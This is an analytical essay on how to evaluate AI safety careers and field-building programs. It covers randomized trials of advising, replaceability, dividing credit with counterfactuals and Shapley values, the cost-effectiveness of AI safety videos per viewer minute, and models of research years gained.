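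*Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomized trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work helping animals. One tested an advising call of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. Staff randomly invited 68 of the 134 people who applied for a call and 161 of the 321 who applied for the course. The rest received an email apologizing that the service was not available to them. Six months after each person applied, staff surveyed both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress.

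People invited to either service generally scored higher than people who weren't, except on attitudes. Staff included everyone they had invited and had data for in the comparison, whether or not they took part. This is the right method because people who finish a course are more motivated than those who drop out, and only 42 of the 161 finished this one. But when Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with different methods, it found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The trials were probably too small to detect such effects. Even if everyone had answered, the course trial could have reliably detected only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more in an outcome that a third of people reach, and the trial of calls only gaps of about 23 or more.

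Not everyone answered, and more people dropped out of the control groups than out of the invited groups. David Reinstein, who had advised on the studies, noted that the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways the services could not have caused. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but the uneven dropout made them less comparable.

Reinstein suggested calculating bounds on the effect. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the invited group, 70 people reply, and 35 of them have changed careers. In the control group, 50 reply, and 20 of them have changed careers. To make the response rates equal, an analyst removes 20 of the invited group's replies. The share of the remaining 50 who changed careers is 30% if all 20 people removed had changed careers, and 70% if none had. The control group's share is 40%, so the effect is between minus 10 and plus 30 percentage points.

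Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids the dropout problem. Staff thought the results looked promising, but they described their ratings as subjective, and most people need longer than that to change jobs. Reinstein recommended continuing the LinkedIn checks with a rater who did not know which group each person was in.

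With a bigger budget, a trial can randomly assign thousands of people and follow them for years. In *Future to Discover*, a Canadian project that began in 2004, researchers in New Brunswick randomly assigned 4,390 students from 30 high schools to career education, financial aid, both or neither (Renee, 2022). *Education and Labour Market Impacts* (2020), a report from HEQCO, Ontario's advisory body on higher education, covers participants from grade 9 to their mid-20s. Renee explains that such a long follow-up matters because encouragement may get more students to enroll without leading to more degrees or higher earnings. This can happen because some of the extra students may gain little from college. A documentary could likewise bring MATS or BlueDot more participants without adding many AI safety researchers.

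Randomization can also work with very strong candidates. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) randomly offered high-achieving African graduate-school applicants mentoring and help with the costs of applying. In the control group, 16% enrolled in Europe or North America, and the offer nearly doubled that rate. Without a control group, the program could have counted everyone who enrolled as a success, although about half of them would have enrolled anyway.

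One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS randomize a single application round. Kidd objected that with only a few years left before AGI, every cohort counts, and that a lottery could waste top mentors' time on weaker fellows. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he couldn't make them accept someone they didn't want. He also doubted that the results would change much. These are good arguments against randomizing the whole pool, but they are weaker against another commenter's proposal of a lottery among applicants whom mentors consider about equal. Staff would announce the rules in advance and give the losers a certificate showing they had made the shortlist.

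### Comparing people who never applied

Podcasts and videos have no rejected applicants to compare with, so the closest model may be a study of a conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, surveyed people before a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia and again six months later. They asked the same questions of people who did not go, mostly from a mailing list, and compared how much each group had changed. They did not ask attendees what the conference had done for them, because people who enjoy an event tend to believe that it helped.

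Fodor and Tidmarsh found no convincing effect on 20 measures, including donations, friendships and job applications. The two groups were very different at the start. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, and the others to 3.1. The comparison can still be valid, despite one reader's objection, if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. But that is hard to believe if, as Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected, one group was mostly students and the other mostly settled professionals.

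The null result is also weak evidence against a small effect. With 78 people in total, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size that seemed likely, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The conference organizers expect most of the value to come from a few attendees who find a new job or collaborator, and a survey that compares averages would probably miss them. A study of podcast listeners would have both problems, and probably a smaller effect to detect.

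Another option is to build a comparison group from official records. The British government's Employment Data Lab does this for organizations that help people into work. For a careers program run by the Social Mobility Foundation, DWP's *Employment Data Lab Analysis* compared participants with similar people over seven years, using measures that analysts had chosen in advance. Nobody had to answer a survey. But the lab reports on benefits and employment, so a BlueDot graduate who joined an AI safety team would presumably look the same in its results as one who joined a bank.

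### If someone else would have taken the job

All of these methods estimate whether the participant would have got there anyway, but they don't account for replaceability, the possibility that someone else would have filled the job. If Ruth had not joined the London nonprofit, it would probably have hired someone else, so the gain to the field is only the difference between her and that person. According to Thomas-Walters, a placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good.

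Suppose that Ruth's work is worth 100 units a year and that the runner-up, Amir, would have done work worth 90. If Amir goes back to his job at a bank, the field gains 10 units a year. But he may take another AI safety job and displace Bea, whose work would have been worth 80. The two jobs then go to Ruth and Amir, for a total of 190, instead of Amir and Bea, for a total of 170, so the gain is 20. In a longer chain, the gain is still the difference between the value of Ruth's work and that of the person who ends up outside the field. An employer who compares Ruth only with the runner-up will therefore tend to underestimate the field's gain.

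This calculation assumes a fixed number of jobs, all of them filled. If the nonprofit would have found nobody suitable and left the post empty, the gain is the full 100. If it would have hired Amir after searching for another four months, the field gains four months of Ruth's work and then 10 units a year.

Some kinds of jobs are harder to fill than others. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, people who recruit and train others, and grantmakers. Żurek also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026. If she is right, an additional junior researcher is likely to displace another, while an experienced manager who moves from industry after hearing a podcast may fill a post that would have stayed empty.

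*The career and the community* (2019), a blog post, describes how people in the effective altruism movement misread the claim that it was short of talent as meaning that it needed more people in general. Talented graduates applied for jobs, failed to get them and became disillusioned. A rise in applications can harm applicants if there aren't enough jobs.

People who defend talent programs also argue that if a few researchers do most of the valuable work, hiring the best candidate instead of the second-best could matter more than filling ten other posts. This argument depends on employers being able to tell which candidate is best, and the ratings of the 60 junior researchers suggest that they often can't.

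A stronger reply is that the number of jobs isn't fixed. When Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, he created jobs for others without taking one from anyone. Jesse Hoogland, whose research agenda led to another new organization, Timaeus, made a more modest claim than Hobbhahn's. He thought something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. But new organizations need money, and if a funder would otherwise have spent the same amount on expanding an existing team, some of the new jobs replace ones that team would have added.

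Programs can also help employers even when they don't change who gets hired. A hiring manager with 300 applications can start with the people MATS has already selected. When a commenter raised this point, Thomas-Walters accepted it and suggested asking managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

She also proposed asking employers, each time they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person had not applied. 80,000 Hours already does something similar when it counts the people it found whom an employer was not otherwise considering. Managers may overrate their own choices, just as alumni may overrate the program, but managers can look at the other candidates' applications. Researchers could check the answers against how long jobs stay open, how often employers advertise them again and how many people apply for each. Thomas-Walters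 had not seen any public test of this kind, and asked readers with hiring data to get in touch.

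## Dividing credit among organizations that reached the same person

Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has said that a student club, the Harvard AI Safety Team, was probably "fairly counterfactual" in getting him to take AI safety seriously. He thought that a conversation with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat probably made the difference in his getting his current job, and that interning at Redwood, through MATS or otherwise, was necessary for it. His account is one of several that a Coefficient Giving grantmaker collected in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

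If Kaufman is right, and if he would not have interned without MATS, then the club, the retreat and MATS can each truthfully claim that the field would have one fewer researcher without them. A funder who adds up these claims would count three researchers instead of one.

*Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) describes the same problem with donations. Suppose four organizations each spend $500 on reaching a donor who then gives $1,000, and each counts the whole gift. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey compared this with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when an employee found that the deaths attributed to four diseases in one country exceeded the country's total deaths. Some of those figures must have been wrong, but organizations' counts of career changes can all be right even when they add up to more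 than the number of people who changed careers.

### How 60 careers become 90

Suppose 100 people like Ruth could each hear a podcast, take a course, do both or do neither. None would go into AI safety if they did neither, 10 would if they only heard the podcast, 20 if they only took the course, and 60 if they did both. All 100 did both, so 60 of them now work in the field.

Suppose a podcast and a course together lead to 60 careers. Without the podcast there would be 20, so its counterfactual impact is 60 − 20 = 40 careers. Without the course there would be 10, so its impact is 50. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 90 careers when only 60 exist.

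Separately, the podcast would produce 10 careers and the course 20. Together they produce 60, so the extra 30 depend on both, and each organization's figure includes all 30.

The essay *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* attributes the mistake to adding the separate impacts. An analyst compares the actual world with one that has the course but no podcast to find the podcast's impact, and with one that has the podcast but no course to find the course's impact. Their joint impact requires a third comparison, with a world that has neither, which gives 60.

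The essay also warns against assuming that everyone else would act as before. If the podcast closed, the course's staff might notice the drop in applicants and buy advertisements that recovered 12 of the 40 lost careers. The podcast's counterfactual impact would then be 28 careers.

### Five ways to divide the credit

| Rule | Podcast | Course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 60 | 0 | 60 |
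| Last contact | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Each one's own counterfactual | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The table assumes that everyone heard the podcast before taking the course. A program that asks where people first heard of AI risk credits the first contact, and one that relies on tracked links usually credits the last. Both methods are easy to use, and neither counts anyone twice. But crediting the first contact gives the podcast 20 people whom the course would have brought in by itself, and crediting the last lets an organization gain credit by emailing people the day before a deadline.

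Equal shares are also simple. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, according to Rose, when a respondent named a workshop that two organizations had run together, staff gave each half the credit. They usually split credit for an 80,000 Hours coaching call evenly between the organization and the coach. But equal shares give organizations credit just for being present. If all 100 people had also subscribed to a newsletter that changed nobody's mind, its publisher would get 20 of the 60 careers.

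The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what an organization adds over every order in which the organizations could have reached the person.

| Order of arrival | Podcast adds | Course adds |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, then course | 10 | 50 |
| Course, then podcast | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

In effect, each organization keeps what it would have produced alone and the two split the 30 joint careers, 15 each. The newsletter adds nothing in any order, so its credit is zero. With n organizations, the credit of organization i is:

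φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other organizations, including the empty group. The number of organizations in S is s, and v is the number of careers a group would produce.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people trying to do good should use the Shapley value instead of the ordinary counterfactual. Shapley credits always add up to the true total, organizations that contribute equally get equal credit, and the order in which organizations arrive doesn't affect their credit. Sempere notes that a few such properties are enough to determine the formula, so no other formula has all of them.

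The split also depends on who counts as an organization, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose the podcast has a producer and a separate sponsor, and wouldn't exist without both. If they count separately, they get 15 careers each and the course gets 30. The podcast's total credit rises from 25 to 30, although nothing has changed for the 100 people. Sempere found a larger effect in an invented vaccination campaign, where a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten.

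### When either one would have been enough

Separate counterfactual claims can also add up to too little. If two documentaries make the same case, and either would have persuaded the same 60 people, then removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Yet removing both would mean 60 fewer careers in the field. Sempere illustrates the problem with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Under the Shapley value, each documentary gets credit for 30 of the 60 careers.

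The same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose an employer has one post and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The employer could fill the post just as well without any one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere gives the employer 75% of the value and each applicant 8.3%. (His figures for seven applicants, 85.7% and 2.4%, are those for six.) The two applicants who were not hired get as much credit as the one who was. That may be a fair account of who made the work possible, but it would look strange in a program's list of successes.

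It is hard to know whether overcounting or undercounting is more common. In a reply to Joey, a commenter from 80,000 Hours wrote that the organization rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change, and usually assumed that the person would have made the same change six months to four years later. If every organization were that cautious, their combined claims would seldom exceed the total impact. But Ajeya Cotra's follow-up suggested that 80,000 Hours had claimed too much for its top cases, and other organizations are less cautious. Giving What We Can has defended counting some donors' gifts in full even when the charity evaluator GiveWell also influenced them, arguing that its staff should have a reason to work with those donors. It acknowledged that others disagree.

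### Which rule a funder should use

Sempere's case against calculating each donor's counterfactual impact separately rests partly on an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a $1,000 project that does 10. If both back the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, compared with 10 for funding a small one. But together they do only 15 units of good, when they could have done 20. The Shapley value of backing the large project is only 7.5 units each, so donors who used Shapley values would choose the small projects.

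The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the Shapley value works only when Alice and Bob are deciding together. If Bob has already paid for his half of the large project, Alice's $1,000 does 15 units of good there and 10 elsewhere, but her Shapley value of 7.5 for the large project would lead her to spend the money elsewhere and do less good. Another commenter replied that this misuses the Shapley value, because a payment that can't be undone should be treated as part of the background. That answers the objection, but it makes the Shapley value give the same answer as the ordinary counterfactual.

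A third commenter thought decisions are rarely as fixed as in Ord's example, because large funders watch one another and adjust every year. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and treats the Shapley value as indisputably the right measure wherever people cooperate.

The counterfactual figure is the right one for a donor deciding whether to save the podcast when the course is sure to continue, because 40 careers would be lost if the podcast closed. But many decisions in AI safety involve several programs at once, because Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS. Suppose a foundation like this values each career at $100,000 and could fund the podcast, the course, both or neither. The table gives the value of the careers minus the money spent, under two invented sets of costs.

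| What the foundation funds | Careers | Podcast costs $3.0m, course $2.0m | Each costs $3.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | +$1.0m | −$0.4m |
| Course only | 20 | $0 | −$1.2m |
| Podcast only | 10 | −$2.0m | −$2.2m |
| Neither | 0 | $0 | $0 |

By separate counterfactuals, the podcast is worth $4 million and the course $5 million, so the foundation would keep both under either set of costs. That is right in the first case but wrong in the second, where it would spend $6.4 million on careers it values at $6 million. By Shapley values, the podcast is worth $2.5 million and the course $3.5 million, so the foundation would drop the podcast and keep the course in both cases. It would give up a good investment in the first case and have a larger net loss in the second than if it had kept both.

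Sempere gives an informal proof that donors who maximize Shapley value per dollar will together get the most for their money. But the proof treats every dollar as a separate participant, while a foundation reading annual reports sees one total per organization. The foundation can find the best choice by comparing the career figures in the four rows, which are also needed to calculate a Shapley value. A credit rule is therefore useful to a funder of both programs mainly for reporting and rewarding past work.

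Even there, no organization has much reason to adopt the Shapley value first. If only the podcast's staff switched, a reader would see 25 careers for the podcast and 50 for the course. The figures would be 40 and 50 if neither switched, and 25 and 35 if both did. Sempere acknowledged this problem. When four parties are all necessary, an organization that switches makes its work look four times as expensive.

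### What a joint count would need

A funder who only wants to know how many people entered the field can count each person once without dividing credit. The closest published equivalent is a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one program that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. Someone who named three such programs still counts once in the 60%.

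University groups came first with 82 people, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and effective altruism conferences with 38. Those three alone make 186 mentions, and the 60% is about 197 people, so many people probably named more than one program. Coefficient Giving has not published the combinations people named. The survey reached people partly through the organizations it was evaluating, and respondents knew that a funder was asking. Their answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Only six people named MATS, which was much smaller then.

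Organizations have shared a questionnaire at least once. In 2020, Open Philanthropy lent its survey to 80,000 Hours and to CFAR, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, and coordinated contact with the people they wanted to ask about. Staff left those answers out of the main results because the two organizations had chosen people differently. In the main survey, 217 of the 242 people invited (about 90%) replied. Open Philanthropy paid each person $200 for a form that probably took about three hours.

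Staff would need a shared identifier to match records between programs. Email addresses could serve, though matching would fail for someone like Ruth, who may have used a personal address for BlueDot and a work one for MATS. Programs could avoid exchanging names by turning each address into a code with the same secret key, held by a neutral party. A consent box on the application form could also cover the matching.

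The organizations would also need common questions, a common definition of an AI safety job and the same follow-up date. It would help not to ask what share of the credit a program deserves. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recalled that when policy groups were asked this, they gave answers such as "40%" that were hard to interpret, and that it worked better to ask when the change would have happened without the group.

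No group of AI safety organizations appears to have published a matched count of this kind. One reader of Joey's post proposed a shared, anonymous database for donations, and the same idea would work for careers.

A matched list would correct the headcount but would not show how many careers each combination of programs would produce among the same people, which the Shapley value requires. There are four combinations for two programs, eight for three and 1,024 for ten. People who choose both a podcast and a course are also likely to be keener than people who choose only one, so comparing their careers would exaggerate how much each program adds to the other.

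Researchers could separate the effects of two programs by randomly assigning people to one, the other, both or neither, as in the Canadian trial *Future to Discover*. This would be expensive, because measuring how much the programs reinforce each other takes about four times as many people as measuring one program's average effect with the same precision.

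## From viewer minutes to the cost of a career change

A foundation choosing between a podcast and a course needs to know what each will cost and how many career changes each will produce. AI risk media projects usually have cost figures but no count of the career changes they led to. Nobody appears to have published the cost of a career change that began with a video. People have published the cost of viewers' attention, based on YouTube's counts, and models that use many assumptions to estimate years of research from the number of program participants.

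### What a dollar buys in attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing each channel produced per dollar. Abramovitch, who also ran the poll in which everyone named Robert Miles, thought it was the first public attempt of its kind. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message

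They then divided the total by what the videos cost. For example, if a 20-minute video gets 100,000 views and the average viewer watches a third of it, the total is about 667,000 viewer minutes. If the three weights are 6, 0.5 and 1, that becomes 2 million quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $20,000, each dollar bought 100 quality-adjusted minutes.

Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel. YouTube doesn't publish how much of a video people watch, so he assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators, and used a creator's own data instead when he could get it. He calculated costs by adding the value of the creators' time, including unpaid time, to their direct spending and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors.

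The better channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people the average world income to watch videos would yield about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8. They put a Super Bowl advert at about 8 as well, or 24 after weighting its mostly American audience threefold. Most of these comparison figures have no quality weights, so part of the channels' advantage comes from the weights.

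AI Species, which makes explainers, and *The Cognitive Revolution* had the best results. *The Cognitive Revolution* ranked so high partly because its results were divided by its net cost. Abramovitch put its costs over two years at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, for a net cost of only $250,000.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the results as plain views per dollar. The table sets them beside the costs that Abramovitch used.

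| Channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| *AI in Context* (one video) | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | $250,000 after revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1,000,000 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,000 | 5 |

Counting views gives a 30-second clip the same weight as a two-hour interview, which is why the clips do so well. Counting minutes instead favors long videos. The choice of unit changes how channels rank, and neither unit measures whether viewers did anything afterward.

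### Where the weights came from

An audience chosen at random from the whole world would have a quality of 1. Abramovitch expected most real audiences to score between 1 and 10, though one consisting only of the US president might score a billion. He gave every channel at least 2, because people who watch videos about AI have internet access and free time, and gave Miles 12. He and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American about 7, but they cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

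Fidelity measures how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average Miles video. Someone who would trade four minutes of another channel for one of Miles's should give that channel a fidelity of 0.25. No other channel got more than 0.5. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. A funder who wants career changes and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable would give a video calling for a pause an alignment of 0.5. The two weights overlap because Abramovitch's definition of fidelity also includes how important the message is.

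The product of the weights was 12 for Miles, 0.2 for Trazzi's YouTube channel, *The Inside View*, and 0.1 for his TikTok clips. A minute of Miles's videos therefore counted as much as 120 minutes of the clips. Trazzi objected that one of his most-watched videos was an interview with Miles. He proposed 2.7 for the YouTube channel. For TikTok he first proposed 2.0, then halved it to 1.0 when another commenter doubted that people scrolling through short clips absorb much.

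Abramovitch replied that clips of other people's podcasts convey a message poorly, and that people who disagreed should put their own weights in his spreadsheet. That is a fair reply about alignment, which depends on values, but audience quality is partly factual, and a program could check it by comparing the applicants each channel sends.

Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, suggested looking at what advertisers pay. By his account, YouTube advertising brings in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and 10 to 100 times less for short videos. Creators can't choose these prices, which is an advantage, but the prices reflect how likely viewers are to buy things. They may therefore be very low for someone MATS would value highly, such as an unemployed physics graduate.

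### The corrections

Several creators disputed the raw numbers, and some of the corrections were large.

Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute podcast covered the institute's whole channel, including popular short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about one million views, which at the listed cost of $500,000 is two views per dollar instead of 35. He also thought 33% was about three times too high for the share of a long podcast that people watch, since viewers of his own watched 12% on average. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast figure was one of his roughest estimates.

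The estimate for the TikTok clips had been 18 viewer minutes per dollar. Trazzi found that its number of minutes was too low by a factor of about ten. He also counted only the four weeks his grant had paid for, at $2,000 a week, and got 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch accepted that his number of minutes could be wrong, but not his cost. He argued that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, so his time was worth $26,000 whether or not anyone had paid him. Otherwise, creators could improve their results by not taking a salary. Dividing the 4.15 million minutes that Trazzi counted over the longer period by $26,000 gives 160 minutes per dollar. After adjusting for quality, that is 16 with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with Trazzi's.

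Abramovitch is right about unpaid time. A funder wants to know what more of the same work would cost, and few people can work unpaid indefinitely.

Miles's figures changed even more. Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes and $1 million in costs, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that his channel had 46 million minutes, and that his appearances on the Computerphile channel added an estimated 97 million. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in funding. Together, his numbers give 479 minutes per dollar, or 144 if his ten years of work are still valued at $100,000 a year. But Computerphile also spent money on those videos and supplied the audience. Crediting Miles with every minute while leaving out Computerphile's costs would overcount in the same way as two programs each taking full credit for the same person's career.

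Chen said he was more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a single quality-adjusted minute. The corrections make even the rankings doubtful, since individual entries changed by factors of 9 to 17 and most of the differences between channels are smaller than that. Abramovitch did not want the estimate to cause large shifts in funding. He also noted that it measured the average effect of the money spent so far, whereas a funder needs to know the effect of additional money.

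Averages from existing channels are also biased because, as a commenter pointed out, they leave out people who started a channel, failed to find an audience and gave up. A funder backing a newcomer takes on that risk, so the average for surviving channels will be too optimistic. The host of the *Doom Debates* channel made the opposite complaint, that counting only past views undervalues young channels that may grow. Abramovitch declined to include growth forecasts because every creator could argue that their channel would grow quickly.

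### Minutes, emails and changed minds

A larger dispute was about whether viewing time is the right thing to count. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that it is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act, which Abramovitch had said was the aim. His main example was a May 2025 video by a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, about how quickly viewers could email their political representatives using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to many fewer emails.

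Trazzi attributed the difference to persistence, because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to send the email. He proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view, and adding weights for how original a video is and how neglected its niche.

This would be an improvement if the action were sending an email. It is less helpful for careers, as Trazzi partly conceded, because a video may be the first step in a change that takes years. Sending an email takes seconds, and viewers who do so may be no more likely than others to apply for a fellowship. His formula also keeps the weight for audience quality, so it can count the same thing twice. If machine learning students are more likely to apply for a course, a video that reaches them will already have a higher application rate, so the weight should cover only how much more valuable each of these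 applicants is.

Dickens objected that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Another commenter asked him to choose between 100 million people watching a two-minute video and 4 million watching an hour-long one. He was unsure, but fairly confident he would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that one long view is worth roughly 17 to 25 short ones, not far below the 30 you would get by counting every minute equally. If the value rose with the logarithm of the minutes, as Dickens suggested, a long view would be worth only about six short ones. Nobody had data to settle this, and YouTube doesn't tell creators how many minutes each person has watched across different channels.

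One critic compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Nets matter because they prevent malaria, and likewise a minute of viewing has no value unless something follows from it. Another critic said a fuller model should cover the whole sequence from money spent to videos made, people reached, changes in attitude, changes in behavior and lower risk from AI. She suggested that creators, whom Abramovitch had asked mainly about costs and viewing, could also supply some of the missing data, such as clicks through to career advice and offers of help they had received.

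The Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers and magazines, had gone one step further along this sequence. Its founder said in the same discussion that it had surveyed people about its articles and videos, and that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and did not change back. Multiplying that share by its audience, he estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. He thought his audience figures, which came mostly from circulation, might be too high, and people may read more attentively for a survey than when leafing through a magazine. Even so, the share of people who changed their minds is more informative than the time they spent reading, though the share who then did something about it would still need to be measured.

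### What two documentaries cost

80,000 Hours has published more detailed accounts of its videos than most creators have. Messinger gives the cost of the first two *AI in Context* documentaries, counting about 450 hours of staff time for each (she assumed the second took as long as the first).

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
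| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

Dividing $174,000 by 419,000 hours gives $0.42 per hour rather than $0.39, so one of the inputs must have been slightly different. Abramovitch had counted $126,000 for the first video because he used a lower figure for staff time.

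The team spent almost the same amount on each video, but the second cost more than three times as much per hour watched. Before the first release, the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. At 30,000 views and the same average viewing time, the *AI 2027* video would have cost about $34 per hour watched. A funder who has to decide before a video is made therefore faces uncertainty far greater than the difference between any two channels in Abramovitch's list.

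Messinger also tried to compare an hour of video with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach and are probably less engaged, but more of them would never have found the organization otherwise. She thought an hour of video could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. The equivalent of one reading hour would then cost $0.33 to $33 for the first documentary and $1.17 to $117 for the second. Messinger thought that even at one three-hundredth, the cost was at the lower end of what 80,000 Hours finds worthwhile in other programs. Her claim is easier to believe for the first documentary, at $33, than for the second, at $117.

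The same range is too wide to settle whether to promote videos or articles. When 80,000 Hours first turned some of its articles into videos, it estimated that promoting the videos cost about 100 times less per extra hour of attention than promoting the articles. If a video hour is worth a third of a reading hour, promoting videos gives about 33 times more value per dollar, but if it is worth a three-hundredth, promoting articles gives about three times more.

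### Models of research gained

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, instead commissioned models that start with the people in a program and estimate how much useful research they will do over their careers. One set, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers events for working researchers, and another covers programs for students.

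Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. It stands for 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the field of machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs). For each participant, the calculation is:

Type of researcher × ability × the sum, over the next 60 years, of (research time × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

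A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of one. The program's benefit is the difference between total research years with it and without it. In the simplest example, a $100,000 program shifts the work of 100 scientists toward safety by 0.01 on the relevance scale for 60 years. Each scientist contributes 0.6 research years, so the program gains 60 research years at about $1,700 each.

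The table gives their results for real programs and for two hypothetical grants, with the cost per research year calculated from the published totals.

| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
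| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize contest at a conference | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Funding an outstanding scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Funding an outstanding PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 research years because the modelers assume the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant, then apply a small discount. A research year is therefore very different from a year of someone's career, so a funder can't compare these costs directly with a new researcher's salary.

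The social event looks extremely cheap because it cost about $15 per person, for an estimated 350 attendees, and the modelers assumed that it moved attendees' research very slightly toward safety for years afterward. That may be true, but nobody measured it. The values in the models came from surveys of people who run such programs and from the center's own staff. The modelers described most of the values in the student models as first guesses, and they had not been able to discuss the Atlas figures with its main organizers. They cautioned that a program with a low score could still be worth running.

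A documentary is more like the social event than a fellowship, because it reaches many people cheaply and probably affects most of them very little. If 350 viewers of the *AI 2027* video were researchers of the same kind, and it influenced them as much as the social event supposedly influenced its guests, the same method would attribute 150 research years to the video at about $1,100 each, a result that depends entirely on the assumed influence.

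The models discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, mainly because the first people in a new subfield can shape its direction. At this rate, work that begins three years after someone sees a video is worth about half as much as work that begins immediately. Work that begins eight years after, which is typical for an undergraduate who takes a doctorate, is worth about a sixth as much. Discounting, along with allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, cut the estimated benefit of the student programs by factors of about 20 to 70. People who think safety research will be more useful once AI systems are more advanced would discount much less, or not at all.

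### From views to program entrants

The San Francisco workspace Mox used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators. It doesn't explain the calculation, but Chen had mentioned plans for such a fellowship when he published the YouTube estimate, so the number probably came from there. Mox therefore had an interest in a high figure. It is still a convenient starting point for working out what an additional program entrant might cost:

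Cost per entrant = minutes per view ÷ (viewer minutes per dollar × extra entrants per view)

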